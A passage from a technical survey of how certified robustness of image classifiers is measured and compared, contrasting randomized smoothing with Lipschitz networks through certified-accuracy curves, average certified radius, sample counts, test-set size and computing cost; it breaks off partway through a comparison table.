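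The vote can also do worse than the base classifier. If the right class had 49% of the votes on every image and a single rival had the rest, the base classifier would be right 49% of the time and the vote would always be wrong. The vote's error rate is at most twice the base classifier's, because the right class has at most half of the probability wherever the vote is wrong. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) uses a similar distinction from the theory of how classifiers generalize to new data, between a Gibbs classifier, which draws one network at random for each prediction, and the majority vote over all the networks.

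The certificate covers the majority vote, so its accuracy is the one to report alongside certified accuracy.

### Formats for a fair comparison

Plotting each model's whole curve shows its clean accuracy together with its certified accuracy at every radius. The ranking of two models is clear if one curve is higher at every radius, but if the curves cross, as those of AOL and LipNeXt do, the ranking depends on the radius. The researcher still chooses which models to plot, and may compare a "representative" model of one method with a poorly chosen model of the other. The plotted range also matters, since a plot that stops at 72/255 would omit the larger radii where AOL leads.

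Comparing models at equal clean accuracy removes the effect of trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy. At r = 1.0, Salman and colleagues' best certified accuracy is 16 points above Cohen and colleagues'. Cohen and colleagues' model has 66% clean accuracy, and a SmoothAdv model with the same clean accuracy certifies 33%, so at least 11 of the 16 points remain after matching. At r = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 has 77% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy, and a SmoothAdv model with the same clean accuracy has 57% certified accuracy. That 15-point lead is the same as the lead between the two envelopes.

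Trockman and Kolter's comparison of their Cayley layer with BCOP, an earlier orthogonal layer, needs no adjustment because the Cayley networks were slightly ahead on both clean and certified accuracy. They averaged 75.33% clean accuracy and 59.16% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, against 75.11% and 58.29% for BCOP.

When no two models have the same clean accuracy, a researcher can interpolate linearly between two models at a fixed radius. Points on the line give the expected accuracies for a user who chooses one of the two models at random and keeps it. If the user tossed a fair coin to choose between Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, the expected clean accuracy would be 71.5% and the expected certified accuracy at r = 0.75 would be 28.5%.

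When a researcher compares models with equal clean accuracy, the accuracy chosen can favor one method. At 85%, the larger LipNeXt has no counterpart among Cohen and colleagues' classifiers, whose best clean accuracy is 83%. Whether abstentions count as errors also affects the comparison. If CERTIFY's abstentions lower a smoothed classifier's clean accuracy from 79% to 77%, it will be matched with a deterministic network at 77%, which may have gained robustness by giving up those 2 points.

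A two-axis frontier compares models without fixing one level of clean accuracy. For a given radius, the researcher plots each model's clean accuracy against its certified accuracy and keeps the models that no other model beats on both. Among Cohen and colleagues' four classifiers at r = 0.5, this excludes the σ = 1.00 model, which has lower clean and certified accuracy than the σ = 0.50 model. Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.50 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy by 1 point.

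For the ten Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compare, the frontier depends on the radius:

| Radius | Networks on the frontier |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | larger LipNeXt |
| 72/255 | both LipNeXt networks |
| 108/255 | both LipNeXt networks, SLL, AOL |

At radius 108/255, SLL is on the frontier only because no single network beats it on both clean and certified accuracy. Choosing randomly between AOL and the smaller LipNeXt, with suitable probabilities, could match SLL's clean accuracy of 73.3% and give an expected certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with SLL's 47.1%.

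A frontier can only move outward as researchers add models, so comparing frontiers favors the method they tuned most. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) addresses this for networks trained with interval bounds by giving every method the same evaluation budget and searching a general, expert-designed range of settings. Most methods then achieved better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than previously published, which suggests that some of the earlier rankings reflected tuning effort. An equal budget can still favor a method whose good settings are easy to find or happen to fall within the chosen range. Selecting models on test images also still inflates their measured accuracy, so the frontier models need a final evaluation on images not used in the search.

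## Average certified radius as a single score

When two certified accuracy curves cross, neither model is better at every radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports a single score, the average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with zero for every image the classifier mislabels or abstains on. The paper uses the score for smoothed classifiers, but it applies to any certifier that returns a radius.

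### Area under the curve

The average certified radius equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. In a test set of m images, a correctly classified image with certified radius R adds 1/m to the curve at every radius from 0 to R. It therefore adds R/m to the area, and these contributions sum to the average certified radius.

In the five-image test set from the start, the four correct images have radii of 0.10, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.70, and the mislabeled one counts as zero, so the average certified radius is 1.36/5 = 0.272. Certified accuracy is 80% up to a radius of 0.10, 60% from there to 0.24, 40% to 0.32 and 20% to 0.70, so the area under the curve is also 0.272.

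The next table shows the score calculation for a 1-Lipschitz network and for a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, on the same four invented images.

| Image | Lipschitz margin | Lipschitz radius | Votes for the right class | Smoothing radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.240 | 90% | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.502 | 100% | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.099 | 50.4% | 0 (abstains) |
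| 4 | wrong label | 0 | 20% | 0 (wrong label) |
| Average | | 0.210 | | 0.317 |

With a bound-propagation verifier, the user has to estimate the area under the certified accuracy curve from a grid of radii. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so multiplying each interval's width by the certified accuracy at its right end and adding the results gives a lower bound. For the larger LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, the published points give a score of at least 0.25. They give no upper bound because the table ends at a radius of 0.424.

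A method can have a higher average certified radius than another but lower certified accuracy at some radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues' MACER training method had an average certified radius of 0.556, and SmoothAdv had 0.538. MACER had higher certified accuracy up to r = 0.5, but at r = 0.75 it had 43% against SmoothAdv's 47%.

### A high score for a constant classifier

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that returns the same class for every input can reach any score if the sample count n is large enough. Each image of that class gets the largest radius that n allows, and this radius grows without limit as n increases. At n = 100,000 it is 3.81σ. Each class in CIFAR-10 contains a tenth of the test images, so the classifier's score there is 0.38σ.

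Increasing n to exploit this is impractical. With σ = 1, the constant classifier needs about 24 million copies per image to score 0.5 and about 10²⁴ to score 1. Increasing σ is much easier because noise does not affect a constant classifier. With σ = 2.5 and the usual 100,000 copies, it scores 0.95, above the best CIFAR-10 score of 0.844 in Sun and colleagues' tables.

More noise can also raise a useful classifier's score while lowering its accuracy. Sun and colleagues' own training method scored 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, but its certified accuracy at r = 0 fell from 76.6% to 59.3% and 42.0%. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) selects the noise level that gives each method the largest area under the curve. That rule would select the σ = 1.00 classifier from these three, despite its 42.0% accuracy at r = 0.

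Lipschitz networks, which are certified without samples or noise, have the same weakness. A network that always gives "cat" a score of 1,000 and every other class zero has a certified radius of at least 707 on every image. Its average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is at least 70.7.

Subtracting the certified radius of each mislabeled image prevents this. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) defined such a score for 1-Lipschitz networks in *Pay attention to your loss*. With two equally common classes, a constant classifier then scores zero.

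Béthune and colleagues proved that the classifier with the highest score can still mislabel nearly half the inputs, even if the classes do not overlap. For example, suppose cats and dogs alternate along a line, with one extra dog at the far left and one extra cat at the far right. The highest-scoring 1-Lipschitz function rises steadily from left to right, so it has only one decision boundary. If the alternating stretch is long, the function mislabels about half the animals.

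### Rankings that change with the sample count

Sun and colleagues compared two classifiers on an invented task with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always returns the same class, while the other labels every image correctly with 90% of the votes. The last row extends their comparison to the usual sample count.

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | 90% of votes on every image |
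|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

Which classifier scores higher changes twice as the number of copies increases, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher, because its radii keep growing while the other classifier's approach 1.28. The certified accuracy curves show a difference that is lost in the average. With 100,000 copies, the other classifier certifies every image at r = 1, while the constant classifier certifies half of them.

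The ranking of real networks can also change with the number of copies. Seferis and colleagues measured the scores of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers on 500 images. With 50 copies, the σ = 0.50 classifier scored 0.206 and the σ = 1.00 classifier scored 0.202. With 100 copies, they scored 0.276 and 0.284. These gaps are small enough to depend on the choice of test images. Using the standard procedure, Zhai and colleagues found that the σ = 0.50 classifier scored higher, at 0.491 against 0.458.

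A newer approximation seems to rule out such changes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate that sampling multiplies the average radius by about 1 − 1.64z/√n, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The estimate assumes that p_A is above 0.7 on nearly all images. For a model that answers questions about images, they found that 100 copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 copies gave, which is close to the prediction.

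The sample count can change how classifiers rank, because it does not shrink every classifier's score by this same factor. The formula uses a normal approximation to the vote count, which fails when p_A is very close to 1. In the invented task, going from 100 to 10,000 copies multiplies the constant classifier's score by 2.1 and the other's by 1.6.

### Easy images and hard images

Average certified radius rewards improvements on images that a smoothed classifier already handles well. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising an image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising the right class's probability from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds the same amount, although only this second change turns an error into a certified correct answer. An increase from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

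The two changes are equal in terms of distance, since each forces an attacker to move an image 0.7σ farther. Sun and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for users who care about a particular radius. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the user expects perturbations of up to 0.25, only the second change helps.

The score has strongly influenced research. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of the papers customized the model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius alone, without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius.

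To test how far a focus on easy images could raise the score, Sun and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training with Gaussian noise:

1. Partway through training, they dropped the images on which the base classifier gave the right label to fewer than 40% or 50% of noisy copies, depending on σ. This removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.50 and 42% at σ = 1.00.
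2. They trained more often on images with larger estimated radii.
3. They used an attack to replace harmless noise with noise of the same length that fooled the base classifier, so that easy images still had something to teach it.

The table gives scores and certified accuracies (in per cent) on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50. CAT-RS has the highest score of the earlier methods.

| Training | Score | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
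|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Gaussian, hard images dropped | 0.627 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

With all three changes, the score is 35% higher than with Gaussian training, but certified accuracy at r = 0 is 9.4 points lower. Dropping the hard images explains little of that loss. On its own, it lowered certified accuracy by 0.3 points at r = 0 and raised it at every larger radius shown. It clearly lowered accuracy only at σ = 1.00, where far more images were dropped and accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%. At σ = 0.50, the altered noise had a larger effect, lowering accuracy at r = 0 to 63.4% when used alone.

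The full method had the highest score at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, but its lead over CAT-RS was clear only at σ = 1.00 (0.844 against 0.815). At σ = 0.25, its average over three training runs was 0.561, just below CAT-RS's 0.562. On ImageNet, the full method came close to the best earlier scores but did not beat them.

Sun and colleagues conclude that average certified radius has biased the field towards methods that neglect hard images. Their experiments show that such methods can score well, but not that researchers adopted them because of the score. SmoothAdv gave up accuracy at small radii for larger certified radii in 2019, a year before Zhai and colleagues introduced the score to smoothing.

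### Comparing smoothing with deterministic certifiers

In the four-image example, the Lipschitz network scores 0.210 regardless of the sample count. If the vote shares stay the same, the smoothed classifier scores 0.141 with 100 copies, 0.224 with 1,000 and 0.317 with 100,000, so it overtakes the Lipschitz network somewhere between 100 and 1,000 copies.

Horváth and colleagues' decision stumps show how large the effect can be on real data, because they certified the same ensembles both by sampling and exactly. Estimating the areas from their MNIST results for σ = 0.5 gives these scores:

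| Certification | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 copies | 0.7 |
| 1,000 copies | 1.1 |
| 10,000 copies | 1.4 |
| 100,000 copies | 1.6 |
| Exact | at least 2.1 |

Even with 100,000 copies, sampling lowers the score by almost a quarter, mostly because it cuts off the curve at a radius of 1.91. If a table listed the last two rows as different methods, the deterministic one would appear much more robust, although the classifiers are identical.

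One remedy is to measure the area only up to a radius that both certifiers can reach. With a limit of 1.5, the stumps score 1.34 whether they are certified with 100,000 copies or exactly. Dividing the area by the limit gives the average certified accuracy up to that radius, so a constant classifier on CIFAR-10 scores only 10%. With a limit of 0.424, linear interpolation gives an average of about 65% for the larger LipNeXt and 63% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25. The result still depends on the limit, and a limit of 0.424 excludes about a third of the smoothed classifier's full area.

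### The distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the score with the distribution of p_A, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 noisy copies of each image. A plot shows, for each p from 0.5 to 1, the share of test images that the base classifier labels correctly with probability at least p.

A reader can use the plot to estimate certified accuracy for smaller samples without running the network again. For example, Sun and colleagues take σ = 1.00, r = 0.5, 100 copies and α = 0.01, which requires a p_A of about 0.81. Their classifier reaches that on 31.6% of test images, so its expected certified accuracy is about 31.6%, compared with 36.5% under the standard settings. This is an approximation because an image with p_A just above 0.81 can fail by chance and one just below can pass. Like any projection from 100,000 copies, it is also unreliable for much larger samples.

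A radius can also be converted back into p_A. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 61% at r = 0.25, so about 61% of test images have a p_A of at least 0.845.

The distribution is essentially the certified accuracy curve with probabilities instead of radii on the horizontal axis, so it still gives no single ranking when curves cross. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots, Gaussian training is best for p from 0.5 to about 0.65 at every noise level, and other methods do better at higher values. The plot also doesn't show how σ affects the radius. A p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.15 at σ = 0.12 but 1.28 at σ = 1.00, so a low-noise classifier can look better on this plot while certifying much smaller radii.

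A deterministic certifier has no votes and therefore no p_A. The closest equivalent for a Lipschitz network is the distribution of margins, which Brau and colleagues use to express certified accuracy. This distribution is the certified accuracy curve with every radius multiplied by √2 · L, so plotting it separately adds no information. A verifier that returns only "certified" or "unknown" at one radius does not provide a margin distribution.

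The distribution of p_A is therefore most useful for comparing smoothed classifiers that have the same σ but were tested with different sample counts. Readers can also use it to compute a smoothed classifier's expected certified accuracy curve at a chosen n and α, then plot that curve against a deterministic certifier's on the same radius axis. Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius when n and α are fixed, but the result is an upper envelope that can combine several classifiers.

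## Test images, training data, model size and computing cost

Certified accuracy depends on how robust a classifier is and on how much of that robustness its certifier can prove. Suppose one classifier is robust at the chosen radius on 70% of test images, but its certifier can prove this for only 58% of all test images. Another is robust on 62%, and its certifier can prove this for 61%. The second has the higher certified accuracy, although the first is robust on more images. Matching the radius, norm and sample count does not show which of the two factors caused a difference in certified accuracy. Published comparisons also tend to differ in test images, training data, network size and computing time.

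### How many test images

Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet, whose usual test set has 50,000. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues used 1,000. If the m tested images are a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a certified accuracy p is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/m). For the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported at r = 0.5, the margin would be:

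| Test images | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 |

The correction from Theorem 6, which is 1.09 points for 500 images, is in addition to this margin. The margin covers the chance that the tested images are easier or harder than average, while the correction accounts for possible false certificates among them.

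When two classifiers are tested on different samples of 500 images, the difference between their certified accuracies has a margin of error of about ±6.2 points. A deterministic certifier can easily process all 50,000 test images, but comparing its result with a smoothing result on 500 images still leaves a margin of about ±4.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample.

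Several published gaps on ImageNet are smaller than these margins. At r = 0.5, MACER's 57% is 1 point above SmoothAdv's 56%, which is 7 points above Cohen and colleagues' 49%, just outside the margin. At r = 1.5, SmoothAdv and three later training methods score between 37.0% and 39.8%, and Carlini and colleagues' method scores 38.1%. The margin is about ±5 points with 1,000 images for Carlini and colleagues' method and 500 for each of the others, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Carlini and colleagues' 14-point lead at r = 0.5 (71.1% against 57.0%) and 10-point deficit at r = 3.0 (13.1% against 23.4%) are both far outside the margin.

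Using the same images for both classifiers makes the comparison more precise, because only images on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 10% of 500 images, the margin of error is about ±2.8 points. With 10,000 images it is ±0.6, which is still too wide for some comparisons among Lipschitz networks. For example, Hu and colleagues list four earlier designs, trained with generated images, that have certified accuracies between 54.1% and 54.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255.

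### Training data and model size

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier uses a ResNet-110, which has about 1.7 million parameters. The larger LipNeXt network trained without generated images has 256 million, about 150 times as many. Comparing the two therefore favors the deterministic method, whose network is both larger and newer.

Later smoothing systems are much larger because smoothing works with any base classifier, including one built from pretrained networks. The table compares Lipschitz networks with Carlini and colleagues' systems, which combine a diffusion denoiser and an ordinary classifier.

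| System | Dataset | Parameters | Additional training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and Wide-ResNet (Carlini and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50 + 36 million | none |
| Denoiser and vision transformer (Carlini and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50 + 87 million | ImageNet-21k |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 256 million | none |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 512 million | generated images |
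| Denoiser and BEiT (Carlini and colleagues) | ImageNet | 552 + 305 million | larger image collection |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1 to 2 billion | none |

Carlini and colleagues tested how much the outside data mattered on CIFAR-10 by keeping the denoiser fixed and changing the classifier applied to its output. They also tried fine-tuning each classifier (training it further on denoised CIFAR-10 images). The figures are percentages. The last column uses σ = 0.50 and the others use σ = 0.25.

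| Classifier | Outside data | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Vision transformer | yes | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | yes | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer leads the Wide-ResNet by 5 to 7 points at every positive radius. With fine-tuning, it leads by only 2.6 points at r = 0.25 and trails by about 1 point at r = 0.75 and above. Most of its original advantage therefore came from handling denoised images better, which the Wide-ResNet could learn to do from CIFAR-10 alone. The transformer is also more than twice as large, so the table cannot separate the effects of outside data and model size.

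The denoiser's training can also change accuracy without any change to the certifier. At σ = 0.5, the transformer correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one trained on the full range of noise levels.

Lipschitz networks also benefit from more data. Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training set raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. Its certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. At 108/255, the increase from 43.3% to 54.9% moved LipNeXt ahead of Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25, which has a certified accuracy of about 48% (estimated by linear interpolation).

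The effect of model size also depends on the amount of training data. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, increasing it from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points. A comparison at equal model size can therefore favor one method if only that method has enough data to make use of its parameters.

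### Newer smoothing systems with pretrained parts

Some later researchers reuse Carlini and colleagues' components, which removes one difference between papers. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same ImageNet denoiser and BEiT classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained one network to handle both denoising and classification. It first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, then learns the class labels. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is on average 5.3 points higher than Carlini and colleagues', and up to 11.6 points higher at larger radii.

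Reusing the same parts does not guarantee the same results. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, reran Carlini and colleagues' method and then applied their own certification procedure to the same networks. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

| Source of the result | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
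| Published by Carlini and colleagues, without fine-tuning | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 |
| Rerun by Delattre and colleagues | 74.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 |
| New procedure, same networks | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

The new procedure gains 1.8 to 2.8 points over the rerun but stays below the published figures. At r = 0.5, the rerun falls nearly 5 points short of the published figure, a gap too large for sampling error on 10,000 images. Only the comparison with the rerun measures the procedure's effect, because it holds the networks fixed. Comparing the new procedure with the published figures would suggest that it made certification worse.

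Smoothing can average any conversion of the network's scores into class probabilities. Delattre and colleagues' algorithm tries several on each image and keeps the one with the largest certified margin, which qualifies the gain in two ways. The reported radius covers only the chosen candidate, not the whole system, as with any system that picks among smoothed classifiers by their radii. The algorithm also computes every candidate's bound at the full α, so picking the best one raises the chance of a false certificate.

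### The cost of predicting and certifying

Smoothing researchers use so few ImageNet images because certification takes so much computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet certificate on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 15 hours for 500 images. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying all 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about two months on a single GPU. Each noise level requires a separate run.

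Larger base classifiers increase computing time further. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" on ImageNet with 32 images per batch. This probably covers a whole batch, in which case a certificate from 10,000 noisy copies takes about 8 minutes. If it covered only one copy, the certificate would take over four hours. Lei and colleagues report 52 minutes for 10,000 copies with DensePure, which should be slower because it runs the denoiser several times on every copy. The table converts the reported speeds into the computing time for a full test set.

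| Base classifier | Dataset | Noisy copies | Time per certificate | GPU-hours for the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 15 s | 42 |
| Denoiser and vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 2 min | 340 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 100,000 | 110 s | 1,530 |
| Denoiser and BEiT | ImageNet | 10,000 | about 8 min | about 6,500 |
| DensePure | ImageNet | 10,000 | 52 min | about 43,000 |

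The GPUs differ, and the two ResNets ran on an older GPU, so the larger systems need even more additional computation than the rows suggest. Carlini and colleagues limited computation by running the denoiser only once per copy. Step-by-step denoising requires more computation as the number of steps grows, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They also used a tenth of the usual number of copies on ImageNet, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ and may explain part of their deficit at r = 3.0. Lei and colleagues' single network reduces the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85 on average.

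A Lipschitz network gives both the label and the radius in one forward pass. Training it takes more computation. One epoch on ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, or about 2.4 GPU-hours. A network certified by bound propagation also predicts in one forward pass, but certifying the prediction can take far longer. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a single radius could take up to about 2,800 hours.

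With smoothing, predicting a label takes much less computation than certifying it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, while certifying an image took about 700 times as long. Once a researcher has certified the test set, the deployed system can run only PREDICT on new images, unless users want a certificate for each one.

Reported speedups depend on which of these costs they include. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a quick test that they calibrate on other images. They compare the number of forward passes per ImageNet image at a radius of 0.14:

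| Method | Passes for the certificate alone | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Quick test | 1 | 51 |
| Quick test, with smoothing if it fails | 779 | 829 |
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 1 |

The quick test needs 1,950 times less computation than standard smoothing for the certificate alone, but only 39 times less when the label is included, because the system still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies. Like Park and colleagues' surrogate, it limits the average error rate over images but not the chance of error on each one. Training that surrogate takes as much computation as it saves over about 100,000 queries.

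In the same comparison, standard smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.1%, and LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, had 35.0%. Smoothing's accuracy was 21 points higher, but it used 2,000 times as many forward passes.

The number of forward passes is only a rough measure of computing time, because networks differ in size and smoothing also involves other work. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena and colleagues report times for street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Smoothing took 59.8 seconds per image with 60 passes and 63.3 seconds with 120, so most of the time evidently went into the statistical tests for about a million pixels. The Lipschitz network took 0.1 seconds, so smoothing took about 600 times as long with only 60 to 120 times as many passes.

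### Both certifiers on one network

Applying both certifiers to the same trained network removes differences in training data, size and architecture. Cohen and colleagues removed some of these differences by smoothing a network with the same small architecture as Wong and colleagues' networks, but the two groups trained their weights separately. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's higher certified accuracy to Wong and colleagues' training method, which left many filters at zero.

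Massena and colleagues compared randomized smoothing with a Lipschitz bound using the same network weights. Their Lipschitz network labels every pixel in 128 × 128 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. They measured certified pixel accuracy, the share of pixels guaranteed to keep the right label under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1, and counted pixels on which smoothing abstains as errors. For each number of noisy copies, they chose the best of seven noise levels between 0.035 and 0.3. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

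Smoothing needed far fewer copies when each method used its own network. On the street scenes, at the same radius, the Lipschitz network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8%, while smoothing an unconstrained network trained with noise gave 83.1% with 80 copies. The two experiments suggest that smoothing's advantage with few copies comes from the better base network rather than a tighter certificate. This evidence is indirect because the experiments differ in dataset, image size and failure probability. The street-scene comparison also tested smoothing on 100 images and the Lipschitz network on the whole test set.

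The threshold of 1,000 copies may not carry over to ordinary classification, partly because the Lipschitz certificate has an advantage in labeling pixels that it lacks when an image has a single label. It covers all the pixels jointly, so a perturbation can change several pixels' labels only if the squares of their certified radii add up to no more than the square of the perturbation's size. If three pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change at most two of them, since 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.1². The smoothing method certifies each pixel separately, so with the same radii it would count all three as vulnerable.

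Second, smoothing has to keep the chance of any false certificate among 16,384 pixels below 1%. At the strictest step of its correction, the failure probability allowed per pixel is 0.01/16,384. A unanimous vote then needs about three times as many copies as it would for a single label to give the same lower bound. Both effects favor the Lipschitz bound, so the break-even point for whole-image labels is probably lower. Massena and colleagues describe training with noise only for the unconstrained network. A Lipschitz network trained with noise might have suited smoothing better.

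Delattre and colleagues ran a same-network test on whole-image labels. They took a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, trained it with noise of σ = 0.1, and certified it in three ways, using 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 for the two that involve smoothing. Certified accuracies are percentages:

| Certificate | r = 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 60.5 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 0.33 |
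| Lipschitz | 60.6 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 62.6 | 56.6 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 0.42 |

The near tie between the first two rows follows largely from the experiment's design. Delattre and colleagues smoothed with σ = 1/√π, or 0.56, because at that noise level smoothing alone guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same as the network's own. In both cases they divided the margin by √2 to get the certified radius. If the top class has an average probability of 0.9 and one rival has the rest, this formula gives a radius of 0.8/√2 = 0.57, whereas the usual smoothing certificate, σΦ⁻¹(0.9), gives 0.72. The first row therefore understates what smoothing could certify. The formula also limits the smoothing radius to 1/√2, or 0.71, because two probabilities differ by at most 1, and this may explain the lower average radius.

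The combined certificate uses both sources of stability. If a network's class probabilities are L-Lipschitz, smoothing them gives a constant of at most

L · erf(1/(2Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. For L = 1 and σ = 0.56, this is 0.79, which lengthens every radius by 27%. The average smoothing radius of 0.33 accordingly becomes 0.42. The improvement comes entirely from a tighter certificate, since the network and its averaged outputs are the same as in the first row. But the combined certificate covers the smoothed classifier and needs 100,000 passes, whereas the plain Lipschitz certificate needs one.

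### What a shared network leaves out

Comparing the two methods on the same network requires a Lipschitz network, because the Lipschitz bound on an ordinary network is usually too loose to certify much. Smoothing then loses accuracy to a constraint it does not require. Massena and colleagues measured this loss on the street scenes by training the same architecture with and without the constraint, for accuracy alone. Pixel accuracy was 92.1% with the constraint and 94.4% without it. The mean overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives small objects more weight, was 51.8% with it and 64.6% without it. The constrained network was still too fragile to certify well, so they certified networks trained for larger margins, which had even lower accuracy.

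A third measurement would separate the effects. The three measurements would be a Lipschitz network certified with its own bound, the same network certified with randomized smoothing, and an unconstrained network of similar size, trained on the same data, also certified with smoothing. The difference between the first two results would show the effect of the certifier, and the difference between the last two would show the benefit of not having to constrain the network. Massena and colleagues made all three kinds of measurement, but not all on one dataset.

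## Published comparisons recalculated

Published results for smoothing and deterministic certifiers usually differ in several measurement choices at once. Three comparisons include enough detail to correct for some of these differences. One is Cohen and colleagues' 2019 test of smoothing against the networks of Wong and colleagues. The other two compare the 2026 results for LipNeXt with smoothing results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the measurement choices are matched as far as the data allow, smoothing has higher certified accuracy in most cases, but it needs about 100,000 passes through a network for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

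### Smoothing against Wong and colleagues' networks

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three deterministic methods and found Wong and colleagues' to be the strongest. They took three ℓ2-trained networks Wong and colleagues had released, each trained for a different radius. For each image, they used binary search to find the largest radius the verifier would certify. The table lists the settings for both methods.

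| Choice | Smoothing | Wong and colleagues | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | all 10,000 | all 10,000 | yes |
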